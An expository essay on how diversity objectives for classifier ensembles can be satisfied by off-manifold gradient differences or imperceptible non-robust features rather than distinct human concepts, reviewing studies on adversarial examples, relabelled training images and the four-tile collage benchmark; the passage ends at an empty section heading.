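# Non-robust features as a cheap way for ensemble members to disagree

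## Ensembles, disagreement and imperceptible input changes

An ensemble is a group of machine learning models, called members, trained on the same task so that their outputs can be compared or combined. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) points out that an ensemble is generally more accurate than its members, but only if they make different errors on new data. Some training methods therefore add a diversity objective, a term in the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that rewards members for differing. More recently, researchers have used such terms in the hope that, when several human concepts would explain the same labels, each member will learn a different one. But members can also differ by using input patterns that people can't see, in which case the ensemble counts as diverse even though no member has learned a second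 concept.

### A cow on sand

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and every photograph in its training set shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground would both label every training photograph correctly. For a cow on sand, however, the animal rule gives "cow" and the ground rule gives "camel", and the training labels do not favour either answer.

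The best-known version of the example is in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a hypothetical network that classes green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and so fails on cows at the beach. Real systems make very similar errors. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the top five labels that a recognition system gave to photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, "cow" came first, with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow by the sea, the five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for another the closest label was "mammal". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions the reverse error, in which a network may label green hills with no animals a "herd of grazing sheep".

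This may still be true of better models. Models that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on changed data as well. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes much of that pattern to averaging, since widely used benchmarks contain coherent groups of examples on which the pattern does not hold.

The source data are the labelled training photographs. The target data are unlabelled photographs from a changed distribution, on which the classifier will have to work. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls a spurious correlation complete when the intended concept and an unintended feature correlate perfectly on the source data but do not match on some of the target data, as with cows and grass in the example. The result is concept ambiguity, meaning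 that several human concepts fit the labels equally well but give different answers on new inputs.

More source photographs would not remove the ambiguity. If two classifiers each err on at most 1% of source photographs, they can differ on at most 2%, so a held-out set of source photographs will barely distinguish them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make this point for near-optimal classifiers in general. They add that training several models in the ordinary way does not help much, because each tends to learn the same simple features. For example, if grass is easier to detect than a cow, the models will probably all learn to detect grass.

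To find photographs whose classification the source labels don't settle, two ensemble members are trained to fit those labels and rewarded for giving different answers on target photographs. Two grass detectors get no reward because they agree, whereas an animal classifier and a ground classifier disagree on every cow on sand. Lee and colleagues observe that the true label of one cow in the desert is enough to choose between the two classifiers.

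In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an apocryphal story about a military tank detector. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to classify them by brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier for the same labels. When they picked out the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers differed most, a glance at the two most extreme showed that one classifier was detecting tanks and the other light. The post describes a single case and does not explain the algorithm, so it doesn't show how often this works. It does show that the method needs the disputed pictures to differ in some way that a person looking at them can name.

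Ensemble members can be parts of one network. Lee and colleagues use heads, which share their lower layers and differ only in their output layer. The shared layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, and each head applies its own weights to those numbers. In the cow example, one head might put its weight on numbers that track the animal's shape, and the other on numbers that track the colour of the ground.

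### What a small change to the input can do

One can tell whether two members differ by comparing their answers or by comparing what each is sensitive to in the input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, illustrates sensitivity with a classifier that gives a photograph a "cat" score of 96.5%, which drops to 96.4% when one pixel is changed very slightly. Doing this for every pixel and dividing each change in the score by the size of the step approximates the input gradient, which in practice a single backward pass through the network computes. One would expect the gradient's large entries to fall on grass or sand for a classifier that relies on the ground, and on the animal for one that relies on the animal.

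Ross and colleagues measure diversity by comparing the members' input gradients. A small step in the direction in which member *g*'s output rises fastest changes member *f*'s output by an amount approximately proportional to the dot product of their gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the dot product is zero and *f*'s output stays almost unchanged. Their diversity objective therefore penalises the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions. The objective needs no target data and doesn't measure whether the members give different answers.

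The input gradient is also the standard tool for fooling a classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, too small for a person to notice, chosen to change the prediction. The simplest method moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient of the loss. Each change has little effect alone, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, and the method makes all the small effects add up in the same direction. In the best-known example, which the textbook reproduces, a network classifies a picture of something else as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the picture looks unchanged to a person.

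Imperceptible perturbations that fool one model often fool others that the attacker never examined. Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation that makes one network call a cow a camel. If a second, separately trained network also calls the altered photograph a camel, the perturbation has transferred. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to features that the two networks share. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, visible or not. Some of these patterns are non-robust features, which predict the label on natural data but which an imperceptible perturbation can reverse. Two networks trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses them misleads both. An engineer who wants an ensemble to withstand attack therefore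 has a reason, unrelated to human concepts, to make its members differ, so that a perturbation that fools one member fails on the rest.

The last term is the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible images that natural images occupy. Filling a grid of pixels with random colours produces static, and practically never a photograph. A photograph can change and stay on the manifold, for instance when the cow turns its head or a cloud dims the light. If one pixel in the middle of the cow's flank turns bright purple while its neighbours stay brown, the photograph has moved in an off-manifold direction, along which natural data do not vary.

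An imperceptible change to an image can stay on the manifold. A faint pattern that varies among natural photographs lies on the manifold by definition, even if people can barely see it. There is still some support for linking imperceptible changes with leaving the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) finds that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave it. On simple datasets, the attacks that the paper's method confines to the manifold produce meaningful changes, such as a handwritten character losing its tail. However, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an approximated manifold succeed more often than attacks off it, and concludes that leaving the manifold may not be the whole explanation of adversarial examples. Both papers have to approximate the manifold because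 the real one is unknown, which limits how much either can settle.

### Two cheap ways to differ

These losses are roughly the sum of each member's error on the source labels and a weighted measure of how similar the members are. Minimizing the similarity term pushes the members apart, but neither term depends on what people can perceive or name. Two members can lower the similarity term if one relies on the cow and the other on the grass, or if they rely on two different textures that no one could point to. Training produces whichever difference is easier to learn.

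Two classifiers can disagree on every input while using exactly the same features. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier and a twin that returns the opposite answer on every target input. Their objective excludes the twin by rewarding statistical independence between the heads' answers rather than opposite answers, but it doesn't constrain which features the heads use.

Members can satisfy a diversity objective without a second human concept in two ways, and the remedies differ.

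The *off-manifold route* leads to members that differ only on inputs that never occur. Suppose pictures have two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b*, and the second pixel is black in every natural picture, so that *b* = 0. One member computes *a* + *b* and the other computes *a* − *b*. Their input gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with dot product 1 − 1 = 0, so the pair is as diverse as possible by the gradient measure. But both members compute *a* on every natural picture, so they always agree there.

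Real photographs have no pixel that is always black, but they hardly vary along many directions, such as the one that turns a single pixel purple. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) makes the general point that models can have orthogonal input gradients and still produce identical predictions on every natural input, which defeats the purpose of the penalty. The derivation by Ross and colleagues assumes that a small ball around a data point lies entirely on the data manifold. They call this assumption significant, "though not always inappropriate", but it seems a poor one for photographs.

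The *faint-pattern route* leads to members that do disagree about natural photographs, but for reasons no person could see. Suppose most of the cow pictures came from one camera and most of the camel pictures from another, and each camera leaves a slight regular noise in its images. One head classifies by the ground. The other classifies by the noise, plus whatever other cues it needs to fit the remaining labels. The two heads often disagree on target photographs from a mixture of cameras, which satisfies an objective that rewards disagreement. A person who looks through the disputed photographs, as Leask and colleagues looked at their tanks, sees cows and camels on all sorts of ground and finds no principle for sorting the photographs.

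The camera example is invented, but standard image datasets do contain such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues find features in them that are highly predictive yet imperceptible. Daniels and colleagues, whose method rewards disagreement, list as a limitation that members may learn to disagree over unrelated features while still fitting the source labels. They do not say that these features would be invisible, and a visible but irrelevant feature would also fit their description. Their warning is also weaker evidence than an observation of this happening would be.

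How members can satisfy the objective depends on what it measures. Off-manifold differences can satisfy an objective that compares input gradients, but not one that compares answers on natural target photographs, because the answers there are the same. Faint patterns can satisfy both, since members that use different faint patterns give different answers and tend to have different gradients too. A constraint that keeps gradients on the manifold therefore rules out off-manifold differences but may still let members differ through faint patterns. In defences against attack, however, members are typically judged by how they respond to perturbed images, so both kinds of difference count, and the engineer may welcome either.

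The discussion of each case below covers what the objective rewarded and whether anyone has checked that a person could recognise the difference it produced. The relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues come first, because the faint-pattern route depends on invisible features being good enough to classify with. Next is the collage experiment of Teney and colleagues, where the members' gradients can be inspected directly. Two defences follow, gradient-alignment penalties and *DVERGE* (2020), which deliberately gives members different non-robust features. The next three methods are DivDis (Lee and colleagues), D-BAT (*Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) and ACE (Daniels and colleagues). The suspicion that their heads use faint patterns is an inference, and the discussion considers how far the reported results support it. For the last methods, which restrict what members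 may disagree about, the question is which of the two routes the restriction closes.

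## Relabelled images: classifiers trained on imperceptible features alone

Ensemble members can differ through faint patterns only if images contain many that predict the label well enough to classify with. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images that looked mislabelled to people, so that nearly all the helpful information lay in patterns too faint to see. The network then classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, disputed its meaning and extended it to medical images.

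### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. They consider two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1, and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

Let Δ(*x*) be the set of perturbations that an attacker may apply to *x*. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst of them:

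E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

Here inf is the lowest value that any δ in Δ(*x*) can produce. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for γ = 0. It helps classify natural images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose the brightness of a picture averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The strength of a faint pattern averages +0.01 and −0.01 in the same classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each. After scaling, both features have a usefulness of about 0.71. If an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.02, the usefulness of brightness falls only to 0.69, while that of the faint pattern falls to −0.71.

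Ilyas and colleagues also work through the case in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. If the directions vary independently, the best rule weights each one by its average divided by its variance, which here gives the sign of *v* + 100*u*. The rule depends on how large a pattern is relative to its own natural variation, not on whether a person could see it. The weight of 100 makes the rule fragile, since a shift of 0.02 in *u* changes the score by 2.

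Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of a useful non-robust feature vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust double that agrees with it on all natural data. In the earlier example of pictures with two pixels, the second pixel, *b*, is black in every natural picture, so *a* + 1000*b* equals *a* in all of them, but a tiny change to *b* can reverse it. The definition counts *a* + 1000*b* as a useful non-robust feature, although it holds no information that *a* lacks. It therefore puts off-manifold differences and faint patterns in the same category. The relabelling experiment can distinguish them, because a classifier that learned to rely on *b* would have no signal in natural pictures.

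### The experiment

Ilyas and colleagues used two datasets. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs in nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, here a standard image network called ResNet-50, on the normal training images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and search for a small perturbation that makes the classifier give that class. The search takes 100 steps along the gradient and keeps the total change below a fixed limit.
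3. Label the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a cat may enter the new training set as a "deer".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the change to each image was limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by about two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

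In one version, they chose the target classes at random, which leaves the visible content of an image unrelated to its new label. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list. These are the new classifiers' accuracies on unaltered test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
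| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The result is unlikely to be a quirk of the test set, because the CIFAR-10 classifiers also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

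*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measures a weakness in the random version. A perturbation towards "deer" may make a picture very slightly more deer-like in ways that would be visible if they were stronger. Because the random labels are otherwise unrelated to the visible content, even this slight change creates a correlation that a classifier can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. He calls this a weak lower bound, since a more flexible classifier might extract more. So visible features account for a good part of the 63.3%, perhaps more than Goh could show.

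The next-class version does not have this problem. It labels every picture of a cat "deer" and every picture of a deer "dog". A classifier that learned to match these labels to the visible animals would call cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. Goh's linear classifier, trained on this version, reached 6.81% accuracy, below chance.

Ilyas and colleagues checked how often the new network's predictions matched each rule. On ordinary test images, it gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the class predicted by the visible rule 16.2% of the time. For comparison, they built the same kind of training set using perturbations from an adversarially trained classifier, which had learned from perturbed images to avoid features that perturbations reverse. The network trained on that set gave the correct class 5.8% of the time and the visible rule's class 65.5% of the time. This suggests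 that the faint patterns came from the ordinary classifier, and that the new network relied mostly on them even though the visible rule would have fitted the training labels well. This result is the strongest evidence in the experiment, although its accuracies are the lowest.

### Why perturbations transfer

The perturbations came from one network's gradients, but a second network learned from them how to classify natural images. The patterns must therefore be present in natural images, not merely accidents of the first network's weights. This supports the view that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features.

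Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the next-class images they had made with a ResNet-50. A design that learned well from those images was presumably good at picking up the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then trained the same designs normally and attacked them with perturbations computed against the ResNet-50. The perturbations more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the next-class images. The explanation predicts this result, but it is only a correlation across five designs.

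Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network might be distilling the old one, since the labels match the old network's answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because the result holds across different network designs. They propose that it copies features, and a network that copied useless features would do badly on natural images. An experiment by Nakkiran supports them. He built training images whose labels also matched the old network's answers, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

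### Perturbations that carry no usable feature

Nakkiran looked for perturbations that would fool one network and no other. He attacked a single ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, while using ten more ResNet18s trained from different random starting weights. Each step lowered the sum of two losses:

*L*(*f*, *x*, target class) + average over *i* of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, true class)

The first term pushes the attacked network *f* towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten networks, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, on the right one. Under a Euclidean limit of 2.5, ordinary perturbations fooled the attacked network 99.9% of the time and produced the same wrong answer in a freshly trained network 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network 99.3% of the time but transferred only 1.7% of the time.

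Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10. With ordinary perturbations, the new network classified 33.2% of test images correctly. With his perturbations, it classified only 2.8% correctly and gave the class that the visible rule predicts 70.8% of the time. His perturbations had fooled a network but contained nothing that helps to classify natural images. He pictures the gradient as having a component along the manifold, which holds features, and a random component off it. He designed his attack to follow only the random component. This picture is an intuition, and he did not measure the components, but it fits the results.

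In a second demonstration, Nakkiran made images that were all black (every pixel at −1) or all white (every pixel at +1), apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule classifies these images correctly even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, a little under half the distance from black to white. But a ResNet18 that fit nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. A classifier can therefore be fragile because it has overfitted, even if the data contain no fragile pattern.

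Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They also add Nakkiran's perturbations to their plot of transfer against learning. The new point fits the existing trend, since the perturbations don't transfer and classifiers don't learn from them. The two sides therefore agree on the experiments, and they disagreed mostly about how much the original title implied.

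Crawford and colleagues use the name "adversarial bugs" only for perturbations that exploit a blind spot of one trained network. To find them, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average the copies' outputs on an image before and after the perturbation. They then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if to a natural image of another class, and a value near 0 indicates a bug. How common each kind of perturbation is depends on the strength of the attack.

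For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Stronger attacks therefore work almost entirely through patterns the copies share. Bugs are also easily undone by the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. When Crawford and colleagues applied these changes, about 86% of perturbed images of Nakkiran's type went back to their original class, while images with ordinary perturbations kept their target class about 95% of the time.

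The measure assumes that copies of a network learn the same features, which is reasonable for ordinary training but fails for an ensemble trained to be diverse. If a diversity objective made one member rely on a faint pattern that the others ignored, a perturbation of that pattern would fool only that member and would count as a bug, even though the pattern predicts the label. Low transfer within such an ensemble can't show whether its members use different predictive features or just have different bugs, but retraining on relabelled images could, at least in principle.

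### Whether the features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that a classifier trained on labels can learn from these patterns, but deny that this makes them real features, because the features people use ought to help under many ways of learning. They tried three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar descriptions to two altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

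To make training data, they used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, which starts with an unrelated image and adjusts it until a classifier's last hidden layer responds as it would to a chosen image. The adjusted image takes the chosen image's label. It still mostly resembles the unrelated image if the classifier was trained normally, yet a network trained on such images reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the classifier was adversarially trained, the adjusted image visibly resembles the chosen one.

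Li and colleagues used each learning method to train a network on these images, added a linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.307 for the non-robust images and 0.791 for the robust ones. Perturbations transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. Similarly, faint patterns taken from a contrastive model gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning and 18.7% under ordinary training on labels.

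Li and colleagues call such patterns shortcuts specific to a learning method. Their results are good evidence that the patterns reveal little about what an image depicts. But whether the patterns count as "features" matters little for an ensemble, because its members learn from labels and the patterns are useful for classification under that kind of learning.

Filtering the patterns out of the images before training would help, and Ilyas and colleagues partly succeeded in doing this. A network trained in the ordinary way on their filtered images classified 21.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for one trained on the original images. But when Crawford and colleagues attacked such a network at 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one, and most of the successful perturbations used features of the data. They conclude that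 non-robust features had come back, because networks can build the visible features in the filtered images out of many fragile ones.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had proposed something similar in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They hypothesise that many non-robust features respond to small, distinctive parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, one couldn't remove the non-robust features without also removing parts of the animal, and some of these features would be more meaningful to people than random noise. However, two heads that relied on different whisker details would still not have learned two different concepts.

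### Medical images

The faint patterns in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet might come from how people collected and compressed the photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version of the experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The datasets include tissue slides, X-rays, retinal scans, CT and ultrasound. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 and trained every network from scratch so that no features could come from pretraining.

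In all five cases, the network trained on relabelled images scored well above chance. Mouton and colleagues report a balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, of 59.24% on the tissue slides of PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute these results to non-robust features alone, which is probably too strong a claim because Goh's objection to random targets also applies here. They ran no next-class version, and all the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

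In a separate comparison without relabelling, a normally trained network reached 88.55% accuracy on PathMNIST and an adversarially trained one reached 76.08%. On the retinal scans of OctMNIST, the figures were 82.90% and 72.60%. Giving up non-robust features therefore seems to lower accuracy, as one would expect if they are useful, although adversarial training changes other things too.

The ranking reversed when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast. The normally trained network fell to 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, while the adversarially trained one still scored 45.78% and 60.90%. On most of the datasets, the networks trained on relabelled images scored barely above chance.

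Despite this fragility, ensemble members can use faint patterns to disagree, because they only have to be accurate on the source data. If a pattern no longer correlates with the label in the target photographs, a head that relies on it may even disagree more often with a head that relies on the animal.

### Plentiful, but mostly shared

There seem to be many faint patterns that classifiers can learn from, and these may include changes to only a few pixels. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves, for a simple network with one hidden layer, that such sparse perturbations can contain enough class information to learn from. This is relevant to the collage experiment, in which models came to rely on single pixels.

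However, separately trained networks tend to use the same non-robust features. Nakkiran's 82.5% transfer rate was between networks that differed only in their random initialization, and the rate was still 52.1% when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255. Other studies find less overlap. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that different ordinary classifiers are sensitive to almost entirely dissimilar image regions, and that transfer between them is weak. Similarity and transfer were both clearly higher among adversarially trained classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that perturbations made against adversarially trained networks transfer better, and suggests that ordinary networks each rely on narrower cues of their own.

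These results limit how far one can generalise from Nakkiran's figure, but they do not overturn it. Networks sensitive to different regions can still share some features, and his networks all had the same design. How much networks share probably depends on how closely they are related. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect faked images, finds that shared pretraining is strongly associated with transfer. Heads on the same lower layers are even more closely related, because they all receive the same output from those layers.

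Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using a pattern that other networks also use, so ensemble members will not divide the patterns among themselves unless a diversity objective makes them. *DVERGE* applies such an objective by distilling each member's non-robust features and training the other members against them. The invented example shows how little accuracy the members can lose through such a division. Suppose there is a second faint pattern *w*, independent of *u* and with the same statistics. The best rule is then the sign of *v* + 100*u* + 100*w*, which is right 95.8% of the time. Two members that both learn it have identical gradients, so the squared cosine between them is 1. If one member uses *v* + 100*u* and the other *v* + 100*w*, each is still right 92.1% of the time, and the squared cosine falls to about 0.00000001. Both members still use brightness, the only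 feature that a person could see, but a member that used brightness alone would be right only 84.1% of the time.

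## The collage experiment: independent gradients met by single pixels

Two hypothetical members that rely on different faint patterns can bring their squared cosine close to zero and lose little accuracy. Teney and colleagues saw something comparable in real networks. They trained several on images made of four tiles and penalised them for having similar input gradients. The gradient plots showed that each network relied on one or a few pixels. This is probably the most direct demonstration that models can meet a diversity objective without learning a second concept.

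### Why the penalty is a squared cosine

Ross and colleagues wanted ensemble members that agree on the training data but extrapolate differently. Their squared-cosine penalty measures what they call local independence, and it can be derived by considering small random steps.

Add to an input *x* a random vector ε, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and a small variance σ². Over such a short distance each model is nearly linear, so the outputs change by about

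Δ*f* ≈ ∇*f*(*x*) · ε  and  Δ*g* ≈ ∇*g*(*x*) · ε

where ∇*f*(*x*) is the input gradient of *f* at *x*. Each change is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers and is therefore Gaussian itself. The variance of Δ*f* is σ²‖∇*f*‖², and that of Δ*g* is σ²‖∇*g*‖². Different entries of ε are independent, so only products of matching entries contribute to the covariance, which comes to σ² ∇*f* · ∇*g*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels σ²:

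corr(Δ*f*, Δ*g*) = ∇*f* · ∇*g* / (‖∇*f*‖ ‖∇*g*‖) = cos(∇*f*, ∇*g*)

For two Gaussian variables of this kind, zero correlation implies independence. Their mutual information, which measures how much one change reveals about the other, is −½ ln(1 − cos²). It is 0 when the gradients are at right angles, about 0.35 when the squared cosine is 0.5, and grows without limit as the gradients line up. Gradients that point in opposite directions share as much information as gradients that point the same way, which is why the penalty squares the cosine. The full loss is

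Σ (prediction loss of each member) + λ Σ (mean of cos² over the training inputs, for each pair of members)

where λ sets how much diversity counts relative to accuracy.

Ross and colleagues tested this loss on tables of measurements, where it could separate features that people recognise. In one case they predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory values, vital signs and basic facts about the patient. High blood urea nitrogen and high creatinine both indicate kidney failure. Ordinary networks learned that high urea nitrogen raises the risk but that high creatinine slightly lowers it, which confused clinicians. When Ross and colleagues trained two networks with the penalty, one learned that high creatinine raises the risk, and the clinicians could see that the two measurements had been substituting for each other.

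The accuracy benefit depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 training examples, the penalised ensemble ranked a patient who died above one who survived 71.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for networks that differed only in their random starts. With the full data, from over a million patient visits, both scored 75.0%.

Every input in that table is a named measurement. The derivation treats a single pixel the same way, although a pixel has no such meaning on its own.

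### Orthogonal gradients, identical answers

The random step ε moves in every direction equally, including directions that natural data never take. Take the earlier pair *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, for pictures whose second pixel is always black, and add a third input, *x*₂, that neither model uses. With *x*₁ in place of *a*, and *x*₃ in place of *b*, the models are

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₃  and  *g* = *x*₁ − *x*₃

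The gradients are now (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). They are still orthogonal, although both models equal *x*₁ on every natural input. The random steps change the outputs by ε₁ + ε₃ and ε₁ − ε₃, and these changes are independent only because ε₃ moves the outputs in opposite directions. Without ε₃, both changes would equal ε₁.

Projecting the gradients onto the manifold removes the third entry. This leaves (1, 0) for both models, so the squared cosine is 1 and the penalty is now at its maximum.

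The example also shows how the exact form of the penalty matters. With gradients (1, 0, *c*) and (1, 0, −*c*), the cosine is

(1 − *c*²) / (1 + *c*²)

The cosine between the two gradients is 1 when *c* = 0, 0 when *c* = 1 and −0.8 when *c* = 3, and it tends to −1 as *c* grows. The two models behave identically on natural data for every *c*. The squared cosine is lowest at *c* = 1, so minimising it does not push *c* past 1. A loss that uses the unsquared cosine, as in some defences against transferred attacks, keeps falling as *c* grows. The dot product, 1 − *c*², falls without limit. Neither model needs to use *x*₂, which might be the other concept.

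More unused inputs make these solutions even easier to reach. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) study networks with one hidden layer whose training data lie on a flat surface inside a larger space. Training hardly changes a network's sensitivity to directions off the surface, so that part of its gradient stays close to its random starting value. They prove that the cosine between the off-surface gradients of two networks with different random starts is very likely at most of order 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of off-surface directions. They also expect the off-surface part of each gradient to be large relative to the rest. If so, the full gradients are almost orthogonal before anyone adds a penalty.

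Separately trained networks do not always have independent gradients. Ross and colleagues measured mean squared cosines of 0.8 to 1 between the gradients of ordinary networks trained on tabular data. Their tables had few inputs, and the training also shrank weights that the data did not support. Images with hundreds or thousands of pixels are presumably closer to the case Melamed and Caruana describe.

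Melamed and Caruana use the theorem to explain why a classifier calls a film review negative. They train more copies of the classifier and look for words on which the copies' gradients agree, after excluding words with unusually large gradients. In the review they print, this picks out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot", while the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral. Agreement between separately trained networks can therefore be a sign that a direction is meaningful. This makes a gradient penalty look odd, because it discourages that agreement. Networks can also reduce the agreement by adding off-manifold components to their gradients, as *f* and *g* do, instead of learning something else.

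Ross and colleagues name image data as a case where their approximation may fail, and an appendix explains that models can have orthogonal decision boundaries that are equivalent along the dimensions that matter. They propose computing the cosine only from the parts of the gradients that lie along the manifold, and they demonstrated this on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The plain penalty barely changed the models' boundaries on the surface. When they projected the gradients onto the surface first, the boundaries became as different as possible. This required knowing the surface exactly; for real data, they suggest approximating the manifold.

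The loss can also penalise classifiers that rely on independent underlying factors. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves, for a simple model of how data arise, that two such classifiers can have gradients that are not orthogonal. Suppose that one input records the animal, *x*₁ = *z*₁, and another mixes the animal with the ground, *x*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂. A classifier that recovers the animal computes *x*₁, with gradient (1, 0), and one that recovers the ground computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, with gradient (−1, 1). Their squared cosine is 0.5, so the loss penalises the pair of models that an engineer would most like to have, while the two useless models, *f* and *g*, incur no penalty.

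### Four tiles with the same label

To test whether a method finds several concepts, one needs images in which the concepts are known. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, built such images by joining four small greyscale pictures into a square collage. Each tile comes from a different standard dataset and shows one of two classes:

| Tile | Class 0 | Class 1 |
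|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | 1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | pullover | coat |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | automobile | truck |

In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles match the label. A collage labelled 0 always shows two zeros, a pullover and a car. At least four ways of classifying the collages therefore fit the labels equally well. In each of the four test sets, only one tile matches the label, and each of the other three shows one of its two classes at random. A model that relies on the clothing scores well on the clothing test set and about 50% on the rest, so its four accuracies show which tile it uses.

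An ordinary network uses only the handwritten digit, because a 0 and a 1 look far more different than a pullover and a coat do. Training from new random starts does not change this. When Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks without a penalty in 2021, the best reached 99.7% on the MNIST test set, and none did noticeably better than chance on the other tiles.

The score for a set of models is the accuracy of its best model on each test set, averaged over the four test sets. If every model uses only the handwritten digit, the score is about 62.5%. The upper limit is found by training separate models on collages in which only the relevant tile is informative. In the 2022 version of the experiment, this limit was only 85.5%, because even a network trained that way confuses many cars with trucks.

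### What the penalised networks learned

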